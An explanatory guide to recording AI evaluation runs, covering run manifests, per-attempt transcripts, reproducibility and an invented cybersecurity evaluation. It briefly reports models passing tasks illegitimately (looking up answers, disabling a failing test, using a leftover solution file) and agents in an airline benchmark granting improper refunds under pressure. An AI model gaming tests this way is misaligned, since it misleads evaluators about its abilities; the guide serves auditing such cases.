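# Documenting AI evaluation runs: manifests, analysis bundles, publication cards, replication packs and deployment-risk summaries

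## Five documents and the questions they answer

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system a set of tasks, grades what it does and reports a score. Developers use the scores to compare models and to help decide whether to release the most capable ones. Customers, regulators and other researchers rely on the same scores, mostly without having watched the test. How much they can check depends on the evaluators' records of which model they tested, what settings they used, what the model did on each task, how they calculated the score from the grades, and what they think the score means.

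### How an evaluation produces a score

An evaluation is made up of tasks, each a problem with a defined starting point and a criterion for success. In a cybersecurity task, for example, the model might have to exploit a deliberate security flaw in a practice server to retrieve a secret string of characters. A language model only produces text, so evaluators surround it with a scaffold, which is the set of prompts, tools and control loop that let it act as an agent. The scaffold runs inside a harness, the software that gives tasks to the model, runs its environment, and records and grades the outcome.

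An attempt is one try by the model at one task. In a typical attempt, the harness starts a fresh copy of the practice server and passes the task description to the scaffold, which sends it to the model with a list of tools, such as a command line. The model replies with a command, the scaffold runs it and sends back the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget of time or text. Then the grader, which can be a fixed rule, a test program, a person or another model, decides whether the attempt succeeded. The harness stores every step in a transcript.

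Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide also points out that an agent's score measures the model and the scaffold working together, so a new scaffold can change the score even if the model stays the same.

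In an invented example, a developer tests an unreleased model on 100 cybersecurity tasks, with 5 attempts at each, for 500 attempts in all. The developer has switched off the safeguards (the refusals and filters that reduce misuse of the finished product) to find out what the model can do without them. The grader marks 220 attempts as passes, so the raw score is 220/500, or 44.0%.

Before the run, the developer in the invented example also fixed a rule for interpreting the score. Its safety framework names a capability threshold, a level of hacking ability at which the developer must take further protective measures. The rule treats the threshold as ruled out if the upper end of the 95% interval around the score is below 50%. (The interval is a range of values that fit the data reasonably well, and it narrows as evidence accumulates.) If the upper end were 52%, the developer would have failed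 to rule out the threshold, but it would not have shown that the model had reached it.

Evaluation terms vary between organizations. Anthropic calls an attempt at a task a "trial". *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, also uses "trial" but calls a task a "test item". Its "testing run" covers a whole set of evaluations in several areas. Record-keeping needs a narrower definition, in which an evaluation run is one execution of a fixed set of tasks on one model under one configuration. The network notes in a footnote that others often use "benchmark" for a single evaluation and "evaluation" for the whole testing activity, so it helps to check how each document uses these terms before comparing two of them.

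Settings that look minor can affect a score more than the ability the evaluators want to measure. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the open model Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the maximum length of its answers. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. The first score is obviously suspect, but the 51.55% it scored at 256 tokens looks like an ordinary mediocre result, even though 59.2% of the answers had hit the limit. In a second test, Verma generated one set of answers and applied three different rules for extracting the final number from the same text. Accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37% depending on the rule.

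The same thing happens between published results. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, note that LLaMA 65B has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, because the evaluations used different harnesses. In all of these tests, the model simply answers a question. An evaluation of an agent with tools, a server and a time limit has more settings that can go wrong.

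### The five documents

An outsider who wants to rely on a score has several questions about it, and no single document answers them all well. The table matches each question to a document and shows what that document would contain for the invented evaluation.

| Document | Question | Contents in the invented evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Run manifest | Under what conditions did the evaluators make the run? | Exact model version, versions of the 100 tasks, safeguards off, scaffold, limits, grader |
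| Analysis bundle | How did the records become a number? | The plan with the 50% rule, a row for each of the 500 attempts, exclusions, corrections, code |
| Publication card | What should a reader make of the number? | 44.0% with its interval, who ran the test and how, what it does not cover |
| Replication pack | Can someone else obtain it again? | Harness, task files and environments as far as the developer can release them, instructions |
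| Deployment-risk summary | What follows for release? | The threshold finding, the safeguards planned for the product, other evidence, the remaining risk |

A run manifest differs from the methods section of a paper in that a program can read it, check it for gaps and compare it with the manifest of another run. A good manifest also records inconvenient facts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of whether language models used as graders notice what AI-written clinical notes leave out, describes manifests that list any uncommitted changes in the code from which a run started. Without that entry, a reader could fetch the committed version of the code and never learn that the experimenters had used a different one.

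The analysis bundle shows how the analysts got from the transcripts to a percentage, including which attempts they counted, which they excluded and why, and how they calculated the result. In the invented example, the raw 44.0% takes almost no arithmetic, but the interval that determines the conclusion takes more, as does any correction the developer makes after reading the transcripts.

Official advice covers the minimum a publication card should contain. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, Canada's federal department for innovation and industry, asks evaluators to state the intent of the measurement, the methodology, the model and its settings, the limitations with statistical uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. This fits on a page or two. Much of a manifest is of no use to someone reading the card, which is a reason to keep the two documents separate.

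A replication pack contains the manifest, the bundle and anything else an outsider needs to rerun the evaluation. The clinical-notes study again comes close to a working example. It releases the harness, the prompts, the grader configurations, the exact model versions and the manifests, but it includes only complete runs, so an outsider cannot inspect the ones that broke off.

Unlike the other four documents, the deployment-risk summary takes most of its evidence from outside the run. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, an essay on how developers present test results in public, argues that compression is unavoidable but stays accountable if the reader can follow each step: how the tasks yielded a result, how the developer compared that result with a threshold, which mitigations it then applied, and how it judged the remaining risk. In the invented example, the first step gives a result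 of 44.0% and the second compares it with the 50% rule. The run provides no evidence for the last two steps. The developer switched off the safeguards for the test, so it needs separate evidence of how well they work in the product.

### Formats already in use

These five names are working labels, and most published documentation carries other titles. There is not yet much of a standard to follow. NIST, the US standards institute, described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge" in its January 2026 announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

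The formats in common use differ mainly in what they describe. According to the AI Research Center's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026), a model card describes a model, a system card describes an assembled system with its safeguards and conditions of use, and an evaluation report documents one inquiry and its evidence. The paper adds that "system card" has no standardized meaning, since one company may use it for an application's architecture and another for a model family and the decision to release it.

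An evaluation report can combine the substance of a manifest, a bundle and a publication card. One example is the report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated in April 2026. The publication card is closest to the evaluation card, for which *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) and *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) propose separate formats. The manifest is probably closest to the record that Batzner and colleagues designed, which stores the source, model, settings and results of a single run in one machine-readable file. The deployment-risk summary overlaps with the parts of a system card that justify a release.

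Machine learning took the practice of reporting against a fixed list from other fields. In 1996 a group of medical researchers and journal editors published CONSORT, a checklist and flow diagram for reports of randomised clinical trials, so that readers could see how investigators had assigned patients and how many had dropped out. Timnit Gebru and colleagues applied the idea to data with datasheets for datasets, first circulated in 2018, and Margaret Mitchell and colleagues applied it to trained models with model cards in 2019. That year the NeurIPS conference also began asking authors to submit a reproducibility checklist with their papers. Dhar and colleagues find that the older formats fit general-purpose models poorly: a datasheet describes the data but not the model tested with it, and the model card template has no instruction to link each reported ability to the benchmark, prompts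 and metric behind it. Authors also don't always complete the templates. The AI Research Center cites work by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in 2024 and found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were among those authors filled in least often.

### Auditing, recomputing, rerunning and replicating

"Reproduced" can mean several things when people use it to describe a result, so plainer verbs are clearer. In 2019, the US National Academies proposed using "reproducibility" for getting the same result from the same data and code, and "replicability" for getting a consistent result from new data. The Association for Computing Machinery used the two words nearly the other way round until it swapped them in 2020.

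Auditing an evaluation means comparing its existing records with the published claims. An auditor of the invented evaluation would check that there are 500 attempts, that the 50% rule was set before the run, and that attempts marked as passes really are passes. The last check matters because models can pass illegitimately. The international network lists searching for the answers online, disabling a test that would fail, and finding a solution file left in the environment as examples.

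Recomputing means running the analysis code on the stored data for each attempt. The result must match exactly, so anyone who counts the passes in the invented data and doesn't get 220 has found or made a mistake. Rescoring starts one step earlier and applies a grader to the stored transcripts, as Verma did with the frozen answers. A successful recomputation is still rather weak evidence, because if the grader accepted bad answers, every recomputation will give the same wrong total.

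A rerun calls the model again, with the same tasks and settings, and produces 500 new attempts, so its results should not be expected to match the originals exactly. *Pollard* (2026), which describes a system for controlling and replaying AI agents, makes the same distinction between auditing the totals in the paper, which outsiders can do, and new runs on a provider-hosted model, which would be fresh random experiments and not replays. Lowering the randomness setting ("temperature") to zero does not fully remove this variation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that factors such as how a provider batches requests still change the output. A rerun of the invented evaluation could give 214 passes, or 227, without anyone having made an error.

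Replicating with new tasks is the most far-reaching of the four checks. Another team writes or collects 100 new cybersecurity tasks of the same kind and tests the model on them. Only this check directly tests whether the model is good at this kind of hacking, rather than just at the original 100 problems. The model can do much better on the original problems if they leaked into its training data, which is why ISED recommends withholding part of every test set from publication. This check is also the hardest to interpret, because a different score may result from leakage, harder tasks, or a different idea of what counts as the same kind of task.

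### What a reader of "44%" cannot know

Suppose the developer in the invented example reports only that the model scored 44% on a test of cybersecurity skills. The reader cannot tell whether the model passed 44% of tasks or 44% of attempts. The 220 passes might mean that it solved 44 tasks on all five attempts and never solved the other 56, or that it solved 80 tasks twice and 20 tasks three times, and so solved every task at least once. For an attacker who can try five times and recognise a success, the relevant figure is the share of tasks solved at least once, which could be anywhere from 44% to 100%.

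Errors in either direction are also not visible from the number. Some passes may come from loopholes, and some failures may come from a tight budget, a poor scaffold or unsolvable tasks. Anthropic warns that when a leading model never passes a task over many attempts, the task is usually broken. Five attempts are too few to rely on that heuristic, but if 56 tasks have no passes, someone should check them.

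Readers also need to know what the developer tested. A reader who does not know that the safeguards were off may think 44% describes the behaviour of the product on sale. When a score reflects many refusals, a reader who wrongly assumes the safeguards were off may conclude that the model lacks the ability. It would also help to know that the developer tested its own model and has an interest in releasing it.

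Finally, the bare figure omits its uncertainty. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. The invented evaluation has five attempts at each of 100 tasks, and the width of its interval depends on how the analysts treat repeated attempts at the same task. The developer's rule uses the upper end of that interval, so a reader who has only "44%" cannot tell whether the result rules out the threshold.

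## The run manifest: fixing the conditions of a run

Evaluators have to record some conditions in the run manifest during the run because they can't recover them later. They can look up a prompt's wording in their code years afterwards, but they usually can't find out which build of a hosted model answered a request or which default settings the hosting company applied.

Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, is unusually open about what his records lack. He tested whether long instructions describing a scientific profession help the model Gemini 3.8 Flash answer science questions, and found no consistent gain. He called the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosting companies. His records contain the model name he requested, the version of his harness and, for many calls, a response ID, but they don't identify the exact build of the model. He left the sampling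 settings at the provider's defaults without saving their values, and notes that they can't be reconstructed from today's defaults. He also didn't archive the full container images or fix the versions of the datasets he downloaded. These gaps don't make his results wrong, but anyone who repeats the study and gets different numbers will struggle to explain the difference.

### Run, model and server

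A run needs a unique identifier and a start and end time, so that transcripts, scores and later corrections can refer to it. A name that combines only the model and the benchmark isn't specific enough. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a collection of comments from July 2026 on a shared format for evaluation results, mentions two different tests, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, that had the same file name. One commenter asks whether two runs that differ only in their settings would share an identifier, and another replies that the timestamp distinguishes them.

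The time also matters because a provider can change a model without changing its name. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, a framework for experiments on AI agents. TRACE can run the conditions in random order, so that if the provider swaps the model halfway through, the change affects all the conditions and doesn't look like a difference between them.

Evaluators should save both the model name they requested and the one the provider reported in its response. TRACE stores both for every run, along with the exact request. In an example from Batzner and colleagues, a log contains a request for "gpt-4o-mini", while the response metadata identify the model as "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18". Without the dated name, the record could refer to any version that OpenAI has offered under the undated one. The reported name is still an unverified claim by the provider, and some providers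 report nothing more specific than the requested name.

A developer that holds the model's weights can do better by recording their hash. A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. With the common SHA-256 method, it has 64 characters regardless of the file's size. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so matching hashes mean identical files. Hashes also work for task files, prompts and container images. A hash only helps if someone keeps the original file, because nobody can rebuild the file from its hash.

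Identical weights can behave differently on different servers, because hosting companies may store them at different numerical precision, apply different defaults, or convert a conversation into the model's input in slightly different ways. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen tests from HELM, an evaluation harness from Stanford, and compared the results with the official records question by question. On one synthetic reasoning test, the official records for the Pythia model contained empty answers, all scored zero, while the local rerun produced text and low scores above zero. Batzner and colleagues attribute the empty answers to the way the model was served, but warn that without details of the serving setup, a comparison can show that results differ without showing why. A manifest should therefore name the hosting company or, for a local run, the inference engine (the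 program that runs the weights) and its version.

### Sampling, reasoning and repeatability

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks one of the less likely ones. Other settings, such as top-p, exclude the least likely tokens. If the manifest omits these settings, whoever reruns the evaluation will get their own provider's defaults. The manifest should also record the maximum answer length, which strongly affected the mathematics scores in Verma's test.

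Reasoning effort needs two entries as well, because a provider may not do what the evaluator asks. Kassis wanted to test the model with reasoning turned off, but the provider rejected that setting, so he requested "minimal". The token counts he kept showed that the model still produced reasoning tokens in 536 of 586 queries on SuperGPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. With a short prompt, it used 592 reasoning tokens per question at "minimal" and 591 at "low". A manifest with only the requested setting would have been accurate but misleading.

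Even a complete list of settings doesn't make a run exactly repeatable. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, but the output can still change between runs because the computed probabilities vary a little. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. If a machine kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 would come to 100 when added from left to right, because each 0.4 would be lost in rounding. It would come to 101 if the machine added the two small numbers first. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which its chips add up long lists of numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the tiny differences that result can decide which one the model takes, and all the text after that point may diverge.

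A fixed random seed has the same weakness, because it repeats the random draws but does not fix the probabilities. In agent tasks, runs can diverge further, since one different command may leave the practice server in a different state for the rest of the attempt.

Kassis's repeated runs give some idea of how much results vary. He put 280 SuperGPQA questions to the model three times with the same short prompt. Total accuracy stayed between 70.4% and 72.5%, but the verdict changed at least once on 11.1% of the questions. On 60 bioinformatics problems that the model had to solve with tools, the outcome changed on 26.7%, and the three runs had solve rates of 60%, 60% and 50%. Much of this variation may be ordinary sampling, since he did not set the temperature to 0, but it is hard to say how much because the sampling values are lost.

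### Harness, scaffold and limits

The manifest lists the harness's name and version before its settings. Harnesses can word the same multiple-choice question differently and determine the model's answer differently. Some ask the model to write a letter, while others take the option with the highest probability as its choice, without generating any text. The standard example of how the harness can affect a score is still the gap between LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores, which became public in 2023.

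For an agent, the manifest also needs the scaffold's commit, which identifies a saved version of its code, and a note of any unsaved changes. Readers can't correct for an unknown scaffold by adding or subtracting a few points, because its effect can be large and can differ between models. Batzner and colleagues compared published results for two scaffolds, Claude Code and CORE-Agent, on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific papers. Of the two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, one was substantially more accurate with Claude Code and the other was less accurate.

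The record should include the system prompt exactly as the model received it, because a single sentence can change a model's behaviour. Hagar asked six models questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, holding the search results fixed and, in some trials, adding one hidden sentence about the user. When that sentence named a publisher the user liked to read, the model was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to put that publisher among its first three citations. Citing sources is not the same as solving tasks, but an effect this large is a reason to worry about stray text in the prompt. Pi, the harness behind TRACE, looks by default for instruction files and add-ons on the computer where it runs, so a researcher's personal setup could leak into a test. TRACE turns this off and records whatever each session loaded.

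The manifest also records the tools and network access available during the run. Kassis's bioinformatics agents had internet access, although the benchmark forbids looking up the original datasets. He searched their tool calls for database identifiers and search queries, and disqualified any attempt that had tried a lookup. In the first run, he disqualified six of 180 attempts. Readers who did not know that the network was open would have no reason to ask about this check, while those who knew only that it was open could reasonably distrust the whole score.

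Limits on tokens, steps, time and money can make a difference in resource use look like a difference in ability, and readers can't consider that possibility unless the limits are reported. Kassis stopped each bioinformatics attempt at 600,000 tokens or 35 minutes, and scored it as zero if it reached either limit without an answer. The agents solved 56.7% of the problems with a one-line prompt and 46.7% with long professional instructions. The limits, rather than worse reasoning about biology, may explain the gap, because the harness resends the instructions at every turn and counts them towards the token limit. With the long instructions, 88 of 180 attempts ran into a limit, compared with 61 with the one-line prompt. Among the attempts in the first run that finished within the limits, the two solve rates were 87.9% and 87.8%. Kassis rightly cautions that these similar rates don't prove equal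 reasoning, since the prompt affects which attempts finish.

A manifest that sets a limit in dollars also needs to include the price list used to estimate spending. When Kassis spot-checked nine calls, the actual charges were about twice his harness's estimates, which used list prices. At that rate, a cap on estimated cost would have allowed about twice the intended spending.

How much a model can do within a time limit depends partly on the hardware. Over three runs, 42 of Kassis's 360 attempts ran out of time, and some might have finished on a faster machine. Memory can matter just as much. When a program needs more memory than its container has, the operating system kills it, and the transcript may show only a failed command. The grader then marks a failure that had little to do with the model. The manifest should therefore record the hash of the container image, the number of processors,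 the amount of memory, how many attempts shared the machine at once, and whether every attempt got a new container. Kassis emptied the working directory each time but could not guarantee new containers, so files elsewhere might have carried over.

### Tasks, grading, safeguards and attempts

A version number for the task set is useful but doesn't always identify which tasks the model saw. When Batzner and colleagues reran a HELM test on matching product listings, they used the official recipe but got none of the original examples. A change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows from which the recipe drew its sample. Because they had hashed the content of each example, they could see that the two scores were not comparable. The hash in a manifest should cover the tasks the harness ran, after any sampling and shuffling.

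Grading needs the same precision, as Verma's three extraction rules showed. Even a metric's name can be ambiguous. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Batzner and colleagues report that two programs compute the same total error for Llama-2-7B on the same text but give perplexities of 5.47 and 8.79, because the first divides that error by the number of tokens and the second by the number of words. If a model does the grading, the manifest also has to record its name, version, prompt and settings, since a provider can change a hosted grader as easily as the model under test.

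The safeguards entry is the hardest for a harness to fill in, because filters run on the developer's or provider's servers and the evaluator may see only a refusal or an odd error. Someone who knows the setup has to record whether the model had refusal training, which input and output filters were on, and whether the account had special permissions.

Finally, the manifest should record how many attempts were planned, finished, failed and repeated, and why any stopped early. Kassis's SuperGPQA test shows why these counts matter. With the short prompt, 335 of 1,200 questions got no answer on the first pass because the provider's service failed, compared with only 14 with the long instructions. If a missing answer counts as wrong, the scores are 54.0% and 71.6%, so the long instructions appear to help a lot. After Kassis retried the failed calls and kept only the questions with an answer under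 every prompt, the scores were 71.4% and 72.2%. Long prompts about an unrelated profession failed just as rarely, so the expertise in the text was not the cause. The first pair of scores might matter to someone choosing a service to build on, but the second is a better measure of the model's knowledge of science. A reader who sees only one pair needs the counts to know which it is.

### The manifest of the invented evaluation

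The table gives a manifest for the developer's test of 100 cybersecurity tasks. All the entries are invented. The last column shows whether the harness can capture an entry automatically or a person has to supply it.

| Field | Entry | Captured by |
|---|---|---|
| Run | ID cyb-0914-a; 14 September 2026, 08:02, to 15 September, 03:40 (UTC) | Harness |
| Evaluator | The developer's own staff | Person |
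| Model name | Requested: model-x; reported: model-x-0909 | Harness |
| Weights | SHA-256 hash beginning 7c1e | Harness, with access to the weights |
| Server | Developer's internal server, inference engine 4.2 | Harness, if the server reports it |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0, no seed | Harness |
| Reasoning and output | Effort "high"; at most 32,000 tokens per reply; tokens used saved for each attempt | Harness |
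| Scaffold and prompt | Commit a41f9d2, no unsaved changes; full system prompt attached | Harness |
| Tools and network | Command line and Python; practice server reachable, internet blocked | Harness for tools; person for network |
| Limits per attempt | 2 million tokens, 200 steps, 3 hours, $40 at list prices | Harness |
| Container and hardware | Image hash; new container each time; 4 processor cores, 16 GB of memory; 20 attempts at once | Harness for image; script or person for the rest |
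| Tasks | Version 1.3, all 100 tasks, hash of the files | Harness |
| Grader | Exact match with the secret string, version 1.2; no grading model | Harness |
| Safeguards | Variant of the model without refusal training; input and output filters off | Person |
| Attempts | 500 planned, 500 graded, 12 of them after a restart caused by server errors | Harness for counts; person for causes |

The harness fills in most of the manifest, but the entries that matter most to someone judging risk need a person. The safeguards entry also affects how a reader should use the hash of the weights. The developer tested a variant without refusal training, so its weights differ from the product's and the hashes won't match. A person has to explain how the two models are related.

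Entries made by people can be wrong. The developer may believe it has blocked internet access when the containers can still download software packages. It is better to test such settings where possible, for example by having each container try to reach an outside address when it starts and saving the result in the manifest.

### The Every Eval Ever schema

Every Eval Ever, the project that Batzner and colleagues describe, is the closest thing to a common format for these records. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* dates the project's launch to February 2026 and describes the coalition as a cross-institutional effort to improve how evaluators report results. The project centres on a schema, a formal list of the fields that a file must or may contain, which lets a program check each file. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the schema,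 and about 110 more commented less formally.

The schema has five blocks:

- Source metadata identify who produced the result, whether it comes from an actual run or from a document such as a paper, and how the evaluator is related to the developer.
- Model information gives the model's name and how the evaluator reached it, either through a hosting platform or with a local inference engine.
- The generation configuration covers temperature, token limits and similar settings and, for agents, the tools and the container.
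- Evaluation results hold each score with its metric, its uncertainty, and whether a lower value is better.
- Instance-level data, which are optional, hold the individual questions and answers.

The instance-level data go into a separate file with one line per item. The main file can store that file's hash and number of lines, so a reader can detect missing or altered lines. Separating the files keeps the main one small enough to search among many thousands of others, and lets evaluators who can't release their questions still contribute a score.

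Version 0.2.2 of the schema requires a record to contain only the schema version, an identifier, the record's creation time, the source metadata, the harness, the model and at least one result. Each result needs the name of the evaluation, the source of its data, a description of the metric and the score. The time of the run and the entire generation configuration are optional. A record of the invented evaluation could therefore pass the automatic check if it reported the 44.0% score but omitted the temperature, the limits and the missing safeguards.

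Batzner and colleagues chose this deliberately because they wanted to collect existing results from papers and leaderboards. Most of those results lack such settings, so a strict standard would have excluded them. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, which suggests that the choice served its purpose. It also means that a record can be valid without being an adequate manifest.

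Their principle for unknown values is to leave the field out, make its absence explicit, and never silently fill in a default. The *Review summary* from July recommends showing contributors an example in which an unidentified harness has "unknown" as both its name and its version. It leaves open whether "unknown" suits every text and number field, and warns against treating any one policy as final. An absent temperature might mean that the model has no such setting, that the evaluator used a default without seeing its value, or that someone knew the value and lost it. It seems better for a new manifest to use a different entry for each case, because only the third is a failure of record-keeping.

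Each run also gets a random identifier. Batzner and colleagues decided against computing the identifier from the run's settings, which would have given runs with identical settings the same identifier, because no fixed list of settings can be relied on to identify a run. Two runs with the same listed settings may still differ in something nobody listed. Because the identifiers are random, analysts have to find duplicate runs themselves.

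### What harnesses record by themselves

Few people would fill in such a file by hand, so Batzner and colleagues supply converters that translate the logs of three common harnesses into their schema. The contents of these logs are a fair guide to how much of a manifest can be filled in automatically.

Inspect AI, a harness developed by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), comes close to producing a full manifest. It writes a log for every evaluation, with a header that a program can read separately from the much larger record of individual attempts. UK AISI's *inspect ai.log* lists the header's contents: identifiers for the run and the task, the task's version, the IDs of the dataset items, the model and its settings, the server address if the user changed it, the type of container, the source code revision, the versions of installed packages, and the graders with their settings. The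 header also stores the full list of task options, with defaults filled in, and a separate list of the options the user typed in.

The log also records changes made during the run. If an operator changes the time limit halfway through, the log shows the old value, the new value and the time of the change. A function in the software works out the final settings. A manifest written at the start would be wrong after the change, and the final settings would not describe attempts that finished before it, so an auditor also needs the list of changes.

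According to UK AISI's *Log Files* guide, Inspect writes a log even when an evaluation crashes. If the user resumes the evaluation, Inspect reuses the finished attempts, writes the result to a new log with the same task ID, and keeps the old log. This saves money, but the final score can then combine attempts made days apart, possibly with different builds of a hosted model. This is another reason to save the reported model name for each attempt.

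The part of the header that describes the evaluation has no dedicated field for the machine's memory or the developer's safeguards, though evaluators can add anything they want in a free-form section. To save space, Inspect by default saves the raw exchange with the provider only for the first few calls and for errors. This is enough to check that Inspect sent the right settings at the beginning, and users can choose to keep every call.

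HELM spreads the same kind of information over several files. One specifies the model and metrics, another contains every prompt and answer with its time, and others contain the description of the test and the statistics for each question. The Every Eval Ever converter combines them into one record. It uses the time of the earliest request as the time of the run, and if it can't find the hosting platform in HELM's registry of deployments, it fills in a best guess. A platform name in the converted record may therefore have been inferred by the software rather than recorded by the evaluators.

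Conversion can also turn a missing score into a false result. The third converter handles logs from lm-eval-harness, a widely used harness for question-answering tests. When an item in these logs has no numerical score, the converter gives it a score of 0 and marks it incorrect. An ungraded item then looks like a wrong answer, unless the count of failed attempts reveals the difference.

A much smaller design is AuraOne's *eval-run-manifest*, a software package that describes a run in a single file. The file covers the environment, code version, datasets, grader and a check for contamination (test questions in the training data). The package comes only with made-up examples, so it isn't evidence of established practice. Its one notable feature is that the manifest includes a hash of the results and, optionally, a signature. Without the hash, a manifest could accompany the results of a different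 run, and nobody could tell from the files.

### How much to record

There is much less reason to keep a manifest short for a new run than for a database of other people's results. People fill in short forms and abandon long ones, but in a new run the harness can collect most of the fields with almost no effort. A manifest also takes up only a few kilobytes, while the guide to Inspect's logs mentions files of several gigabytes, almost all of which is transcripts.

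If a manifest omits a setting, the obvious remedy is to run the evaluation again, and the cost of doing so depends on the kind of test. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the roughly 230,000 evaluations in their database would cost about $221,000, or just under a dollar each, assuming short questions and answers, a mid-priced model and a second model as grader. At that price an incomplete manifest is tolerable, provided that the model is still available. The invented evaluation has a cap of $40 per attempt, so repeating its 500 attempts could cost up to $20,000 and take most of another day. If the provider has since replaced the model, rerunning the evaluation cannot reproduce the original conditions.

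When an evaluator has time for only a few fields, the best ones to record are those that nobody could recover later. A commit identifier takes a second to save and identifies the scaffold, the system prompt and often the grader and tasks, as long as the repository survives and contained everything that ran. The remaining effort can go to the reported model name, the provider's settings, the hardware, the safeguards and the failed attempts, which no repository holds. Every Eval Ever instead requires fields that a stranger can usually copy from a published table.

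The full manifest may contain details the developer doesn't want to publish, such as internal model names or how a filter works. In that case, the developer can release a shortened copy and keep the complete version. A few fields have to be filled in by a person, which is easiest before the run begins, while the people who configured the server and the filters are still working on them. A harness can enforce this by not starting until someone has filled in the safeguards field, even if the entry is "unknown".

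## Transcripts and per-attempt records: what to keep

A complete manifest records how the developer set up a run, but not what the model did in it. This matters less for a multiple-choice test, where there is little to see beyond the model's answers. But an agent may take hundreds of actions before it submits anything, and most graders check only the end result.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a pass or fail result alone can't support the conclusions people draw from agent scores. An agent that fixes a software bug may have understood it, or it may have copied the real fix from the project's version history. An agent that fails may lack the skill, or its scaffold may have lacked a tool it needed. Someone has to look at the transcript to tell these cases apart.

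### Three ways a score can mislead

Kirgis and colleagues ask whether a score reflects the agent's capability (internal validity), whether that capability would carry over to real use (external validity), and whether the agent would be safe to use (safety evaluation).

Internal validity fails when a loophole raises a score or a faulty test lowers it. Kirgis and colleagues describe two grading faults that lowered scores. On HCAST, a set of software tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, a scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. On CORE-Bench, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, so it underestimated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%. They cite social media posts for both, one by METR and one by Kapoor. Finding such a fault requires comparing the submitted answers with the grader's decisions, so a file that records only passes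 and fails is not enough.

The other two questions arise even when the grader works perfectly. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. On safety, they compare two coding agents that both score zero, one because of a small syntax error and the other because it deletes an entire branch of a project.

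### The airline case study

Kirgis and colleagues tried their approach on τ-Bench Airline, Sierra's test of customer-service agents. The agent talks to a customer played by another model, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a written policy. The usual measure is pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of five independent attempts at a task. Analysts estimate it by dividing the number of ways to choose five successful attempts by the number of ways to choose any five attempts. Eight successes in ten attempts give 56/252, or 22%, so the measure falls quickly as an agent becomes less reliable.

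The study covered 13 models and 50 tasks. The researchers began with tasks that fewer than 5% of attempts passed and on which the more capable models did relatively worse, since that pattern suggests a faulty task. They had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the prompts, transcripts, submissions and official answers, and judge whether the agent's work should have counted as correct. They then checked each task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50: nine had official answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

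The average score roughly doubled because the models had solved almost none of the 25 faulty tasks. A score of 20.8% on all 50 tasks is equivalent to 10.4 reliably solved tasks, and 40.0% on the remaining 25 is equivalent to 10, so the models scored less than 2% on the faulty half. That low score is a good reason to distrust the original average, but it doesn't show how the models would do on repaired versions of those tasks. The instructions for the two model reviewers also covered only failed attempts, so the automated search could find undeserved failures but not undeserved passes.

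The transcripts also showed how often agents gave in to improper requests, which pass rates don't measure. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press for something the policy forbids. A model judge counted how often each agent granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. That difference would matter to an airline choosing between the two, although it comes from only 13 tasks.

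### What to keep for each attempt

Kirgis and colleagues divide the record of an attempt into what the agent receives before it acts, what happens in its loop of actions and results, and what comes out at the end. The table follows that order. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a UK AISI software package for reading very long transcripts. Several entries in the table are records that this package extracts.

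| Stage | Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Before | System prompt, task text, tool descriptions and starting files, as the agent received them | Whether the agent broke a rule or never received it |
| During | Every model output, with tool calls and any reasoning text | How the agent reached its answer |
| During | Every tool result and error message, in full | What the agent knew at each step |
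| During | Summaries that replaced earlier parts of the conversation | Why the agent forgot or repeated something |
| During | Human messages, answers and approvals | How much help the agent had |
| During | Tokens and time for each model call | Whether a limit affected the result |
| During | Container events, such as crashes | Whether the environment worked |
| After | Stop reason: submission, refusal, limit or error | Whether a failure says anything about ability |
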